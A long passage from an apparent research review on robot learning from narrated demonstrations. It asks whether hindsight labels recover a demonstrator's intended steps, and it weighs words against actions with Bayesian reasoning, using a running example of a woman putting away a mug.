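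Ho, Cushman and colleagues explain that such a demonstration depends on a shared understanding that the actor means to convey something as well as to act. The actor can then use a pause, a repetition or an exaggeration to show which actions are essential and which are incidental. Without that understanding, a learner may copy the signals along with the task. For example, a policy trained by behaviour cloning could learn to show every mug to the camera. Algorithms that infer the demonstrator's goal are less prone to this error, and Ho and colleagues found that even standard inverse reinforcement learning did better with demonstrations that people intended as teaching.

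A demonstrator who is asked to narrate for a robot also learns that she is teaching it. If her narrated demonstration differs from a silent one, the cause may be the talking, the teaching or both. Comparing people who narrate with people who don't won't separate these effects if everyone knows that a robot is watching, as they did in Saran and colleagues' study. Separating them would require some people to talk without teaching and others to teach silently.

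### What to ask for

The choice of instruction depends partly on which distortion a researcher can tolerate.

| How the narration is collected | What may change in the performance | What may be wrong with the words |
|---|---|---|
| silent performance, narrated later | little, apart from the effect of being filmed | forgotten steps, reasons made up afterwards |
| "say whatever you are thinking" | it takes longer | few steps named, silence at hard moments |
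| "say what you are doing" | pauses to finish sentences, perhaps more attention to single movements | movements named only because she had to say something |
| "explain why" | often a better performance than usual | reasons worked out on the spot |
| name each step, then do it | a stop before each step | no place for steps she didn't plan, such as wiping a wet rim |

Narrating later avoids most of the reactivity but can lose a great deal of information. In a second study by Whitehead and colleagues, experienced golfers explained their thinking while they played six holes, then gave interviews 10 minutes, 24 hours and 48 hours afterwards. Only 38–41% of the factors they said influenced their decisions were the same during play and in the interviews. The narrow range suggests that waiting two days lost little more than waiting ten minutes. Some of the mismatch may also have arisen because players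 invented reasons during play and later forgot them.

To learn how someone works in silence, a researcher can record a silent performance first and then ask the demonstrator to narrate a second one. If the order of the movements and the pauses match, the narration probably applies to both performances, though the demonstrator could make the same movements while dividing them differently in her mind. If she pauses before putting a mug in a drawer only when narrating, that boundary between steps may well come from the talking.

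However, a robot that is learning to put mugs away doesn't necessarily need her silent routine. The steps that guide her while she teaches are also an intended decomposition, and she may have chosen them because they are easier to learn. Words and movements can also make up for each other's weaknesses. *Show or Tell?* used a teaching game in which teacher and learner did not always perceive the same things. This mismatch hurt teaching with language more than teaching by demonstration, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance. A robot whose camera can't see the wet rim may not know what "this bit" refers to, though it can still follow the cloth. But it needs her to say that dry mugs don't need wiping, because it can't learn that from watching the cloth.

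A narrated demonstration by someone who is trying to teach is therefore often the better choice for a robot learning the task, even if she would never do it that way alone. It is the wrong choice for a robot that has to work beside her and hand her the cloth at the right moment, because that robot has to predict what she does on an ordinary evening, when she is putting mugs away and talking about something else.

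## Do labels written afterwards recover what the demonstrator intended?

A robot that has to predict what someone does on an ordinary evening needs recordings of people who weren't asked to talk. Someone has to label those recordings afterwards, often a person who wasn't there. These hindsight labels can't disturb the performance, and robots learn well from them, but neither fact shows that the labels match the steps the demonstrator had in mind.

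### Writing the question after the answer

*Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (Lynch and Sermanet, 2020) used about seven hours of recordings of people steering a simulated robot arm without a set task. They played with whatever they liked at a desk that had a drawer, a sliding door, a block and three buttons. The researchers cut the recordings into about ten million overlapping windows of one to two seconds. They chose 10,000 at random and showed each to an annotator as a looping clip, with its first and last frames beside it. The annotator answered the question "How do I go from start to finish?" Typical answers were "close the drawer" and "reach for the green button".

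An examiner normally writes a question and then waits for an answer. Here the robot's movements are the answer, and the annotator writes an instruction that would make them correct. Training then adjusts the policy to maximise

∑ₜ log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *ℓ*),

where *s*ₜ is what the robot observes at moment *t*, *a*ₜ the recorded action and *ℓ* the instruction. The sum is high when the policy, given the instruction, assigns a high probability to the recorded actions. For this to teach the right lesson, the instruction only has to be true of what the actions did. The operator's aim doesn't appear in the formula.

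This method, Language from Play, needs labels for only about 0.1% of the windows. In the others, the last frame serves as the goal, so the policy learns to reach a pictured state. The labelled windows teach it to connect words to that ability. The trained policy carried out 68.6% of single instructions across 18 kinds of task, compared with 20.0% for a policy trained on 100 purpose-made demonstrations of each task. Part of the difference came from the amount of data, but with play data reduced to the same amount as the demonstrations, the method still reached 47.1%, even though nobody had performed the play to demonstrate a task.

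Windows are cut at random, so their start and end points are not evidence of where a step starts and ends. The shortest movement in the mug recording, the wiping, lasts four seconds, so no two-second window could contain a whole movement. If a window is equally likely to start anywhere between second 0 and second 28, the chance that it includes one of the four candidate boundaries is two in seven, so most windows would fall inside a single movement. An annotator could correctly label one of these "wipe the mug" without showing when the wiping began.

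Lynch and Sermanet also chose the granularity of the labels. They wanted "open the drawer" rather than a description of fingers closing round a handle, because people are more likely to ask a robot to open a drawer. This reason is sensible, but it concerns the robot's future users, not the operators.

### A slip and an accident

Suppose the woman tries to put the mug in the drawer, but it catches on the edge, slips and lands on the counter. An annotator who sees these two seconds may write "drop the mug on the counter". A robot that later has to drop something can learn from the labelled clip, but the label is false as a record of her steps, because she was trying to put the mug in the drawer.

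A random sample of labels from Language from Play includes "drop the object, and again pickup the object high". The label fits whether the operator dropped the block for fun or lost hold of it and tried again. If a learner treated the drop as an intended step, the robot would learn to drop blocks before lifting them.

The wording of the question makes this error more likely. "Try to put the mug in the drawer" describes what the woman was doing, but it is a poor answer to "How do I go from start to finish?" because a robot that succeeded would finish with the mug in the drawer, unlike in the clip. An annotator who saw a longer clip and had to say what she was trying to do would probably recognise the slip.

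An accident can be harder to spot. Suppose she leans across for the cloth at second 14 and her hip pushes the drawer shut without her noticing. By Anscombe's test, she didn't close it intentionally. Yet "Close the drawer" is a true description of that clip and a useful instruction. Closing the drawer is also one of her steps, though she means to do it ten seconds later. A learner that compared the label with a list of expected steps would find a match and might infer that she closes the drawer before putting the mug in.

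People usually do what they are trying to do, so most labels written afterwards will name something the demonstrator meant. But an annotator who has only the recording can't add evidence about the demonstrator's plan that the recording lacks. Labels still help in practice because no existing learner makes full use of a recording, and people are good at interpreting one another's movements. Where the video fits two plans equally well, the annotator has to guess.

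### Descriptions the operator never had in mind

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, made use of the fact that a description can be true of a movement without matching the demonstrator's aim. They point out that a movement that picks up the leftmost can is also an example of picking up a Coke can, and of a first step towards clearing the table. Anscombe asked which of several true descriptions a person is acting under, but Xiao and colleagues wanted as many true descriptions as possible, because each one can teach the robot another instruction.

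Their operators had recorded 80,000 successful demonstrations in an office kitchen, each in response to one of 551 fixed commands such as "pick water bottle". For 2,800 of these, two people each independently wrote a hindsight instruction, which gave 5,600 pairs. The researchers used the pairs to adapt CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. Their method, DIAL, then used CLIP to choose further labels for the whole collection from 18,719 candidates, about half from people and half from the language model GPT-3.

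The trained policies attempted 60 instructions that appeared nowhere in the training data:

| Labels used in training | Accuracy of CLIP's labels | Success |
|---|---|---|
| operators' commands | | 33.8% |
| commands and human hindsight labels | | 42.5% |
| the same, plus CLIP's labels if at least 20% probable | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| the same, plus CLIP's labels if at least 30% probable | 76.0% | 56.3% |
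| the same, plus CLIP's ten best labels per recording | 57.0% | 35.0% |

Nearly a third of the labels behind the best result were false, but the labels still helped. The difference between 60.0% and 56.3% means little, because each policy made only 80 attempts and 60.0% was the best of six settings. Instructions about position, such as "pick the can in the middle", improved the most, by 22 points. The fixed commands contained no such phrases, so the robot benefited from descriptions that the operators had no reason to think of.

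The accuracy figures come from people who judged whether a label matched the recording, so a label such as "pick up the can on the left" would count as accurate even if the operator never noticed that the can was on the left.

For these 2022 results, both the annotators and CLIP had only the first and last frames. For the mug, these frames would show a mug on the counter and a closed drawer, then only the closed drawer. An annotator couldn't tell where the mug had gone or that the woman had wiped it. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that two frames don't show how the robot carried out an instruction. Newer pipelines, such as LeRobot's, sample frames from the whole recording.

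The DIAL recordings could support a modest test of intention. 2,800 of them have both the operator's command and two outsiders' descriptions, so one could count how often the outsiders named the assigned task. But these commands don't divide the task into steps, and the operators had thrown away their failed attempts, where the aim and the outcome differ most.

### Demonstrators with a known plan

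If a program performs the task, researchers can look up its plan. Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019) used a planner in *ALFRED* to generate 8,055 demonstrations of simulated housework, with about 50 actions each. At least three people then wrote instructions for each demonstration. Their instructions may let us test whether outsiders can find the steps of a known plan.

ALFRED's labels don't test whether annotators can recover the intended division of a task, because the annotators saw the planner's steps before writing. Shridhar and colleagues divided each video at the planner's subgoals and marked the segments with coloured bars on a timeline. The annotators then wrote one instruction for each bar. The plan therefore fixed the number, order and boundaries of the steps, and the annotators chose only the wording. If ALFRED contained a demonstration of someone wiping a mug and the plan had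 a subgoal for it, wiping would have its own bar, and the annotators could not leave it out.

In a later check, other workers read the three sets of instructions for a demonstration without seeing the video and said whether one of them described different actions. This caught errors such as "egg" for "potato", but it didn't test the boundaries either, because it measured agreement between annotators who had all written their instructions to fit the same bars.

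The bars also affect how to read the results of (SL)³, a method by Sharma and colleagues that divided ALFRED recordings using lists without times. Those lists suited the task unusually well because each had one entry for every subgoal in the plan. Someone who summarized the video after watching it without bars might have merged two subgoals or forgotten one.

ALFRED could still provide the missing test, because its simulator can replay every demonstration exactly. New annotators could watch the videos without the bars and mark the steps themselves. But the researchers would have to decide which level of the plan counts as correct, since an annotator who separately listed every action at the microwave would also be describing the plan.

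Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, used a program's plan more directly. They propose that a robot or other agent should learn from people who think aloud while acting, by imitating both their thoughts and their actions. They tried this in BabyAI, a game in which an agent searches a maze of nine rooms for coloured objects. BabyAI includes a program that solves the game's tasks with hand-written rules and keeps track of its current subgoal. Hu and Clune used further rules to translate these subgoals into English phrases, such as "open red door to explore", and generated a million demonstrations this way. The data therefore contain no human thinking, although the paper's title includes the phrase "imitating human thinking".

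One network learns to produce the thought and another to choose the action, and training minimises

loss = −∑ₜ [ *α* log π(*h*ₜ | *m*, *o*₁…*o*ₜ, *h*₁…*h*ₜ₋₁) + log π(*a*ₜ | *m*, *o*₁…*o*ₜ, *h*ₜ) ].

Here *m* is the task, *o* is what the agent observes, *h* is the thought, *a* is the action, and *α* sets the weight given to the thoughts (Hu and Clune used 2). The agent chooses its action based partly on its current thought, so a subgoal it puts into words can influence what it does next.

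The agent learned faster than one that imitated actions alone and finished with a higher success rate. It also outperformed a network of almost the same design that received no thoughts to imitate, so the gain didn't come from a larger network. This is good evidence that knowing the demonstrator's current subgoal helps a learner. It doesn't show that a label written afterwards would help as much, because these thoughts came from the state that was producing the actions.

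The thoughts were also far cleaner than speech. To make them more realistic, Hu and Clune gave each moment a 1% chance of starting a short burst of random actions with a random thought. These bursts affect about 3% of the data, whereas a much larger share of the narration in cooking videos doesn't match the picture.

An onlooker can miss the purpose of an action, as one of Hu and Clune's examples shows. A trained agent has to reach a purple box, but a purple ball is in the way. The agent picks up the ball, puts it down elsewhere and goes on to the box. A hindsight label for the middle of this episode might be "move the purple ball", which is true and would make a good training example. The agent's stated thought also includes the purpose, which was to clear the path. A robot that learned "move the purple ball" as a regular step would look for a ball even when the path was already clear.

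### Purposes supplied by a model

Newer labelling systems also try to supply the purpose. *How to Instruct Your Robot* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) presents DeMiAn, which adds descriptions of the physical motion, the scene, the pose of the arm or hand, and the reasoning behind the action to existing recordings. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-30B, writes all four from the task description, the labels of neighbouring segments and up to ten frames of the segment itself. The segment boundaries come from the existing data or from the researchers, who split some longer demonstrations beforehand.

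The prompt for robot recordings requires a reasoning label that covers why the agent is acting, what it did before and what it should do next. For some of these recordings, the model also receives the true sequence of movements, so it doesn't have to infer the next step from the images. The prompt for videos of people at work requires the model to classify the segment as a preparatory step, the main manipulation or a cleanup step.

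Wiping the mug could be any of the three. It prepares the mug for the drawer, it may be the main job if the woman is drying dishes, and it cleans something. The model will output an answer regardless, and the label "preparatory step" doesn't show whether the images supported it or the prompt merely required a choice.

Kim and colleagues do not report checking these purposes with the people in the recordings. They also describe Thought Cloning as trained on people thinking aloud, although a program generated its training thoughts. Those thoughts look like the purposes in a dataset, but they are translations of the plan that produced the behaviour, while the purposes are a model's later explanations of behaviour.

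The purposes can help a robot even if the demonstrator didn't have them in mind. Kim and colleagues measured their usefulness in simulation, and in one experiment they trained a separate policy with each kind of label. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts. It includes the scene descriptions for comparison because they contain no purposes.

| Test | Task name only | With purposes | With scene descriptions |
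|---|---|---|---|
| pick up an object | 61 | 79 | 77 |
| put an object next to another | 25 | 33 | 26 |
| pick up and place an object | 82 | 78 | 80 |
| place an object, chosen by colour | 41 | 39 | 40 |
| close a toaster oven's door | 60 | 40 | 52 |

The large improvement in picking things up can't be credited to the purposes, since a list of what is in the room did nearly as well. Purposes had a clearer advantage in placing one object next to another, but with 180 attempts per figure, the eight-point gain could be chance. They made performance worse on the oven door, where descriptions of motion did best, at 74%, perhaps because the purpose was already clear and the robot lacked information about how to push.

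Purposes did better in another experiment, in which Kim and colleagues trained a single policy on a mixture of all four kinds of label and varied only the text it received during the test. The policy succeeded in 44.3% of attempts when given the task name alone and in 50.1% when given purposes, the best result for any one kind of label. Each figure comes from 340 attempts, so the 5.8-point difference has a standard error of about four points.

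In the full system, a small model looks at the scene at the start and writes a description, which the policy receives a few seconds into the task. This raised average success from 44% to 49% on one set of tests. The description works as an instruction because it arrives before most of the movement and can affect it. The training labels were written afterwards from recordings, so they had no influence on the demonstrations.

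Asking demonstrators to confirm the purposes the model assigned would be a weak check because of choice blindness. A better test has to start from a plan the researcher knew before the performance.

### Giving people a secret plan

Comparing a performer's own labels with an onlooker's is a natural place to begin, and datasets that collect both kinds of account, such as Ego-Exo4D, may offer material for it. But a disagreement doesn't show which account is closer to the performer's plan, and the two may agree only because both people described the task in the usual way.

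A researcher can get round this by assigning the plans. With the mug, the experiment could go as follows:

1. **Two plans.** Both require the same movements. In the separate plan, picking up, wiping and placing the mug are three steps. In the combined plan, they are a single step, "put the mug away dry", which runs from second 8 to second 24.
2. **Practice.** Participants get one of the plans at random and practise until they no longer need to look at it. Those with the separate plan rehearse the three parts individually, and those with the combined plan always rehearse them together.
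3. **Recording.** They perform the task in silence, so that narrating can't change the performance.
4. **Accounts.** Straight afterwards, each performer watches the recording and divides it into steps. An annotator does the same with the same video and the same instructions. Neither the annotator nor the person interviewing the performer knows the plan.
5. **Scoring.** The researcher compares both accounts with the assigned plan.

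Average agreement would be a poor score. Suppose people mark a boundary at second 14, where the wiping starts, in these shares of recordings (the numbers are invented):

| | Separate plan | Combined plan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Performers | 85% | 25% | 60 points |

If the researcher had used only the separate plan, the annotators would look slightly better than the performers. Comparing both plans shows that the annotators mark a visible change whatever the plan is. Before anyone speaks, the two plans are equally likely. A boundary marked by an annotator leaves the probability of the separate plan at 50%, while one marked by a performer raises it to 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.25), or 77%.

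Annotators might do better than this. People with the separate plan may hesitate slightly before reaching for the cloth, and an attentive viewer could notice it. A difference between the two columns for annotators would show that part of the plan is visible in the movement and that hindsight labels can recover it. With 40 recordings for each plan, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take nearly 400 recordings for each plan, and more if the same people appear repeatedly.

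Performers have an unfair advantage if they can recite the plan from memory. Teaching the plan through practice and photographs, without written steps, would reduce that advantage. The researcher also has to check that people mentally followed the assigned plan, since someone given three steps may soon merge them. To check, the researcher can sound a tone at a random moment in some extra performances and ask people to stop as soon as they finish their current step. If the tone sounds while a performer is picking up the mug, someone following the separate plan should stop with the mug in hand, while someone following the combined plan should continue until it is in the drawer.

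The same design can include failures. If the mug is slightly too tall for the drawer, the performer will try to put it in and then leave it on the counter. The researcher can then count how many annotators write "put the mug in the drawer", as in the plan, and how many write "put the mug on the counter". If half the annotators were asked how to get from start to finish, and the other half what the person was trying to do, the difference would show how much of the error comes from the question they were asked.

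Demonstrations produced by a program can test part of this, because the program's plan is known. Annotators could label ALFRED demonstrations without seeing the coloured bars, or BabyAI demonstrations without seeing the translated thoughts. Comparing their labels with the program's plan would show, at little cost, how well they recover it. It wouldn't show whether a human performer would label their own demonstration more accurately than annotators do.

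Some of the assigned plans should be unusual, because an annotator who writes "open, pick up, place, close" for every mug will often be right about what the demonstrator intended. If an experiment assigns only the usual plan, that annotator will appear to infer intentions from the demonstrations.

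## When words and behaviour disagree, what should a learner conclude?

The woman with the mug mentions opening the drawer, putting the mug in and closing the drawer, but the video also shows her wiping the mug. A learner listing her steps can follow her words and leave out the wiping, or follow her actions and include it. It can also use both to estimate how probable each list is, or ask her.

### Trusting the words

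Words can state a rule that no single movement shows. "If it's wet, wipe it" takes five words, but a demonstrator would need several wet and dry mugs to show the same rule. *Show or Tell?* tested this with 208 pairs of people. Each pair played a game in which objects gained or lost points depending on their colour, their shape and whether they were filled in. The teacher could see the points but couldn't collect anything, while the learner collected objects knowing only what they looked like. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent a written message or replayed the round while the learner watched.

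At the end, learners gave the value of each of the eight kinds of object. In the paper's statistical model, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with messages as with demonstrations for the simplest rules, and about 3.6 times as high for the most complex. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on simpler rules than the true ones, though this effect was weak. Someone who sees the woman wipe one wet mug might similarly conclude that she wipes every mug.

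A learner also has good reason to believe a demonstrator's stated plan even when she fails to carry it out, as when the woman says "now the mug goes in" and the mug slips onto the counter.

### Trusting the actions

A recording of a successful performance shows the movements that completed the task, including any that nobody mentioned. Surgeons who taught an emergency airway operation left out more than half of its steps when describing it, and speakers in instructional videos mention alternatives they never carry out.

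Demonstration also suffers less than language when teacher and learner don't perceive the same things. In an experiment with 284 pairs, *Show or Tell?* hid the colours and shapes from some of the teachers, who could still see where the valuable objects were. Those who wrote messages had to use phrases like "top left". Most demonstrators simply played well, and three quarters of their demonstrations earned the highest possible score.

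*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found a related trade-off with simulated teachers and learners, where demonstration worked better on easy tasks and language on hard ones. However, none of these experiments made words and actions conflict, and they taught rules about objects rather than the steps of a task.

A learner that relies only on the actions still has to divide them into steps. The actions show that the woman wiped the mug, but they fit all 16 ways of dividing the half-minute, including those in which wiping is part of a larger step.

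### Weighing words and actions together

A learner doesn't have to decide in advance which source to believe. By Bayes' rule,

P(plan | words, actions) ∝ P(plan) × P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan, actions).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The learner calculates the right-hand side for each plan it is considering, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

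**P(plan)** is the probability of a plan before the learner examines the recording. The learner can estimate it from other people's demonstrations or from how the same woman usually works.

**P(actions | plan)** is the probability that someone with this plan would do what the recording shows. It allows for slips, forgotten steps and habitual movements. It should also allow for teaching. When Ho and colleagues had people move around a grid of coloured tiles, those showing the task to someone returned to places they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those only doing it. A learner that didn't expect such detours from a teacher could reject the right plan.

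**P(words | plan, actions)** is the probability of what the demonstrator says and leaves unsaid, given her plan and what she did. It depends on her actions because people often just describe what they see themselves doing. Suppose a demonstrator told to describe every movement says "wiping" 95% of the time when she wipes a mug as a planned step, and 90% of the time when she wipes it without having planned to. Hearing the word then adds almost no evidence about her plan beyond what the video shows. A learner that left her actions out of this factor would count the same wiping twice, once from the video and once from the word.

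### The wiping she never mentions

To apply the formula to the mug, we can use some invented numbers. Suppose the probability that wiping is one of her steps is 0.5. If it is, she wipes the mug with probability 0.8. If it isn't, she might still wipe it on impulse or by habit, with probability 0.1. When she is free to talk as she likes, she leaves an intended wipe unmentioned with probability 0.4, and an unintended one with probability 0.98.

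Seeing her wipe the mug raises the probability that wiping was a step to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89. Her silence then lowers it to

(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.77.

Now suppose someone had told her to name every step, so the probability that she would stay silent about an intended wipe was only 0.05.

| What the learner knows | Probability that wiping was a step |
|---|---|
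| nothing about this recording | 0.50 |
| she wiped the mug | 0.89 |
| she wiped it and, free to talk as she liked, didn't mention it | 0.77 |
| she wiped it and, told to name every step, didn't mention it | 0.29 |

The last two rows describe the same movements and the same silence, but they lead to opposite conclusions because she names her steps more reliably in one than in the other. With these numbers, her silence is stronger evidence than the wiping only if she would leave fewer than about 12% of her intended steps unnamed.

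The result also depends on what "not a step" means. The figure of 0.1 assumes that someone without a wiping step seldom wipes mugs. But perhaps her step was "put the mug away dry", which includes the wiping. She would then wipe the mug just as often as someone who treats wiping as a separate step, so both probabilities are 0.8 and the wiping doesn't favour either plan. Only her silence changes the probability of a separate step, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.29, or to 0.05 if she had been told to name every step. So the movement is good evidence that she wanted a dry mug, but almost all the evidence about whether wiping was a separate step comes from what she says or leaves unsaid.

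Under the formula, words can also outweigh actions. Suppose she says "and then I close the drawer" but leaves it open. If she planned to close it, she forgets with probability 0.05 and announces it beforehand with probability 0.6. If she didn't, she leaves it open with probability 0.95 and announces that she will close it with probability, say, 0.01. Starting from 0.5, the probability that she planned to close it is 0.76. In a video for an audience, where speakers often mention things they don't do, the probability of announcing an unplanned step might be 0.3 instead of 0.01, and the result would drop to 0.10.

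Researchers could replace these invented numbers with measured ones by having people in the secret-plan experiment from the previous section narrate some of their performances. The recordings would show how often people mention a step in the assigned plan and how often they mention a movement outside it.

### What a choice of words reveals

Several systems use versions of this formula, though most infer what a person wants rather than how she divides a task. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, studied people booking flights. If someone says "the JetBlue flight" and that flight is also expensive, the airline probably matters more to her than the price, because she could have called it "the expensive flight" and didn't. Without her words, her choice might suggest that she likes expensive flights.

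Their model treats each sentence as a mixture of two ways of speaking:

p(*u* | *ξ*, *θ*) = *α* p(*u* | *ξ*) + (1 − *α*) p(*u* | *θ*).

Here *u* is the sentence, *ξ* is the flight she means, and *θ* is her preferences, given as weights on eight features such as price and airline. *α* is the degree to which she is only picking out a flight rather than describing what she likes. This expression is the last factor of the general formula, with preferences in place of a plan. If *α* is 1 and the learner already knows which flight she chose, her words add no information about her preferences. Likewise, if a demonstrator only describes her movements, her words add no information about her plan beyond what a good video would show.

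To collect the data, the researchers gave one player random preferences, and that player told a partner which of three flights to book. The pairs played 813 games and produced 2,568 sentences. The researchers then tested whether a model given a player's sentences could pick that player's best flight from new sets of three, where random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| What the model assumes about sentences | Best flight chosen |
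|---|---|
| they only pick out a flight (*α* = 1) | 52.8% |
| they only describe preferences (*α* = 0) | 57.8% |
| they do both (*α* = 0.5) | 59.1% |

Combining the two improves results only slightly. A version given the better assumption for each round in advance reached 62.9%, so a fixed mixture wastes some of the evidence. The test used only the 91 games in which the players had communicated best, and ordinary speakers might be harder to interpret.

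Descriptions helped most when the model had only a few sentences, and the flight choices became more useful as the rounds went on. Speakers kept mentioning the same few important features, while each new choice of flight gave evidence about all eight. Demonstrations may follow the same pattern, so a learner watching the tenth recording of someone putting away a mug may learn more from her actions than from her words.

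However, the players never gave a demonstration, so the model had to work out the chosen flight from the sentence. Its component for doing this was right 74% of the time. Lin and colleagues suggest letting people click on the flight they want as well. Each task is a single choice, so their model infers preferences and has no steps to find.

### Learning how someone talks

A learner that uses the wrong model of the speaker will misinterpret her. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, examined this risk with a game about picking mushrooms. A guide can give an instruction ("take the spotted red one") or a description ("blue ones are bad"). The instruction helps only where that mushroom grows, while the description also helps in places the guide hasn't seen. The researchers assume that the guide chooses whichever sentence has the highest value:

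*U* = (1/*H*) *U*(present) + (1 − 1/*H*) *U*(future).

*H*, the horizon, is the number of choices the listener will make after hearing the sentence. If *H* is 1, only the present choice counts. If it is 4, three quarters of the weight falls on future choices.

To test the model, the researchers had 99 people each advise 28 tourists by picking one sentence from a menu for each tourist, which gave 2,772 sentences. As predicted, people preferred instructions for tourists making a single choice and descriptions for those who would go on to other patches. The researchers then compared programs that inferred the value of each kind of mushroom from these sentences. Each program's score is the average value of the mushrooms it would pick in new patches.

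| How the program interprets a sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| literally | 0.79 |
| assuming one fixed horizon for every guide | 0.83 or 0.91, depending on the horizon |
| knowing the horizon in the experiment | 0.93 |
| inferring the horizon from the sentence | 0.94 |

The program that inferred the horizon did slightly better than the one that was given it, because people didn't follow the theory exactly. The first program could treat a guide as thinking further ahead than the experiment required. But like the flight model, it infers only what is valuable.

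A learner could treat a demonstrator's narration habits as unknown in the same way. Suppose the woman with the mug is equally likely to be a thorough narrator, who mentions 95% of her steps, or a sparing one, who mentions 60%. With the earlier numbers for the wiping, the probability that it was a step is 0.65, given that she didn't mention it. The rest of the recording also gives evidence about her habits. She mentions opening the drawer, putting the mug in and closing the drawer, but not picking the mug up. If picking it up was also a step, she is about twice as likely to be a sparing narrator as a thorough one, and the probability for the wiping rises to 0.70. More recordings of her would give better evidence about her habits, provided that the learner is right about some of her other steps.

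### Inferring a goal from a request and a few moves

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, come closest to the full formula. Their system, CLIPS, helps a person whose goal it doesn't know. It assumes that she behaves as follows:

1. She has one of several possible goals, each equally probable at the start.
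2. She makes a plan for herself and the assistant together. The more an action would add to the total cost of reaching the goal, the less likely she is to take it, much as in Luo and colleagues' rationality score.
3. At each moment she speaks with a fixed probability. If she does, she looks ahead in the plan, picks a few of its important actions at random and puts them into a sentence. A language model estimates how likely she would be to express those actions in the words she used.

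CLIPS then works backwards from her moves and words to her probable goals and plans. In one problem, the person asks for a single red key but needs two to reach the red gem. CLIPS infers that she wants the gem and fetches both keys. It can add the step she left out because the goal requires the second key. The same reasoning would not add the step of wiping a mug before putting it in a drawer, because a wet mug can go in too, unless a dry mug was part of the goal.

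The researchers wrote 30 problems for a game with locked doors and four gems, and 25 for a simulated household with six to twelve possible tasks. They measured the average probability each method assigned to the true goal.

| Evidence used | Doors and gems | Household |
|---|---|---|
| words and actions (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| people, from words and actions | 0.67 | not tested |

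Using both the words and the moves clearly helped, and in the game CLIPS did about as well as the 100 people who judged the same kind of problem. However, the researchers designed many of the problems so that the words or the moves were ambiguous on their own. The table therefore shows how much using both can help when each supplies information the other lacks, and the benefit may be smaller for ordinary requests.

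CLIPS also handles silence poorly, because it assumes that the chance of speaking is the same whatever the plan. Saying nothing therefore doesn't change the probability of any plan, and a learner built this way would stay at 0.89 after seeing the woman wipe the mug in silence. Leaving an action out of a sentence does change the probability a little. Suppose she names one action chosen at random from her plan. "Close the drawer" then has a probability of one in three if the plan has three important actions, and one in four if wiping is a fourth, so hearing it would lower 0.89 to 0.86. Both results stay the same if someone has told her to name every step, although that instruction should make a large difference.

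CLIPS, the method from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, infers goals and the actions planned to reach them. It doesn't group those actions into named steps, so an inferred plan could include wiping without showing whether wiping was a separate step.

The assistant chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, so it can act without first settling on one goal. In another problem, the person asks for "the red door" when there are two, and CLIPS opens the one that leads to both of the gems she may want. A robot could handle the wiping similarly. Suppose it estimates a 0.29 chance that the woman wants the next mug wiped, and wiping takes four seconds. It should still wipe the mug if leaving it unwiped when she wanted it wiped would cause her more than about 14 seconds of trouble (4 / 0.29).

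### When words say what matters

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses words to tell a learner which parts of a demonstration to ignore. A robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. If the demonstrator steers the arm in a wide curve, she may want to keep the mug away from the laptop, bring it near the person, or both. The instruction "Stay away from the laptop" resolves the ambiguity, and GPT-4o uses it to mark which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant.

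The system learns a reward, which is a score for how well each state fits the person's wishes. Training minimises the usual error in explaining the demonstrations plus a penalty:

penalty = *λ* ∑ⱼ (1 − *m*ⱼ) | *r*(*s* with *j* changed) − *r*(*s*) |, averaged over the recorded states.

*m*ⱼ is 1 if the *j*th number is relevant and 0 if it isn't. The penalty is large if changing an irrelevant number changes the reward *r*, and *λ* sets the penalty's weight.

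The researchers compared this penalty with a stricter method that sets every number marked irrelevant to zero. Both methods beat a system without such lists when the lists were correct. When GPT-4o wrote the lists and made mistakes, the strict method did badly, while the penalty still helped. The strict method deletes whatever the instruction seems to exclude, so no number of demonstrations can bring it back, whereas the penalty lets demonstrations outweigh a bad list. This is the most direct evidence among these systems for treating words as fallible, although the errors came from a model's interpretation rather than from the speaker.

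Demonstrations can also clarify words. If the instruction is only "Stay away", GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path and suggests meanings that would explain the difference. In tests with six simple preferences, its suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. Similarly, if the woman says "mind the drawer", the wiping may be a clue that she means to keep the drawer dry, because the shortest way to put a mug away doesn't include it.

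Hwang and colleagues report results up to 15% better than earlier methods that learn rewards from language, with up to 4.7 times less data. Programs generated most of the demonstrations from preferences the researchers had specified. For a test on a real robot, two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations, also following assigned preferences. Even a perfectly learned reward for dry mugs would not show that the demonstrator meant one step to end at second 14.

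| System | Evidence | What it infers | Does it find steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | free text about flights | preferences | no |
| Sumers and colleagues | sentences from a menu | preferences and the speaker's horizon | no |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | requests and moves | a goal and planned actions | actions, but no named steps |
| Hwang and colleagues | instructions and arm movements | preferences | no |
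| Mohseni-Kabir and colleagues | named small steps, movements and answers to questions | a hierarchy of steps | yes, partly by asking |

Methods that divide a recording by a list of steps, such as TACO, have the opposite limitation, because they find the steps but assume the list is correct. A learner for narrated demonstrations would need to score different divisions of the recording and also allow for steps the speaker left out, but none of the systems described here does both.

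### Asking

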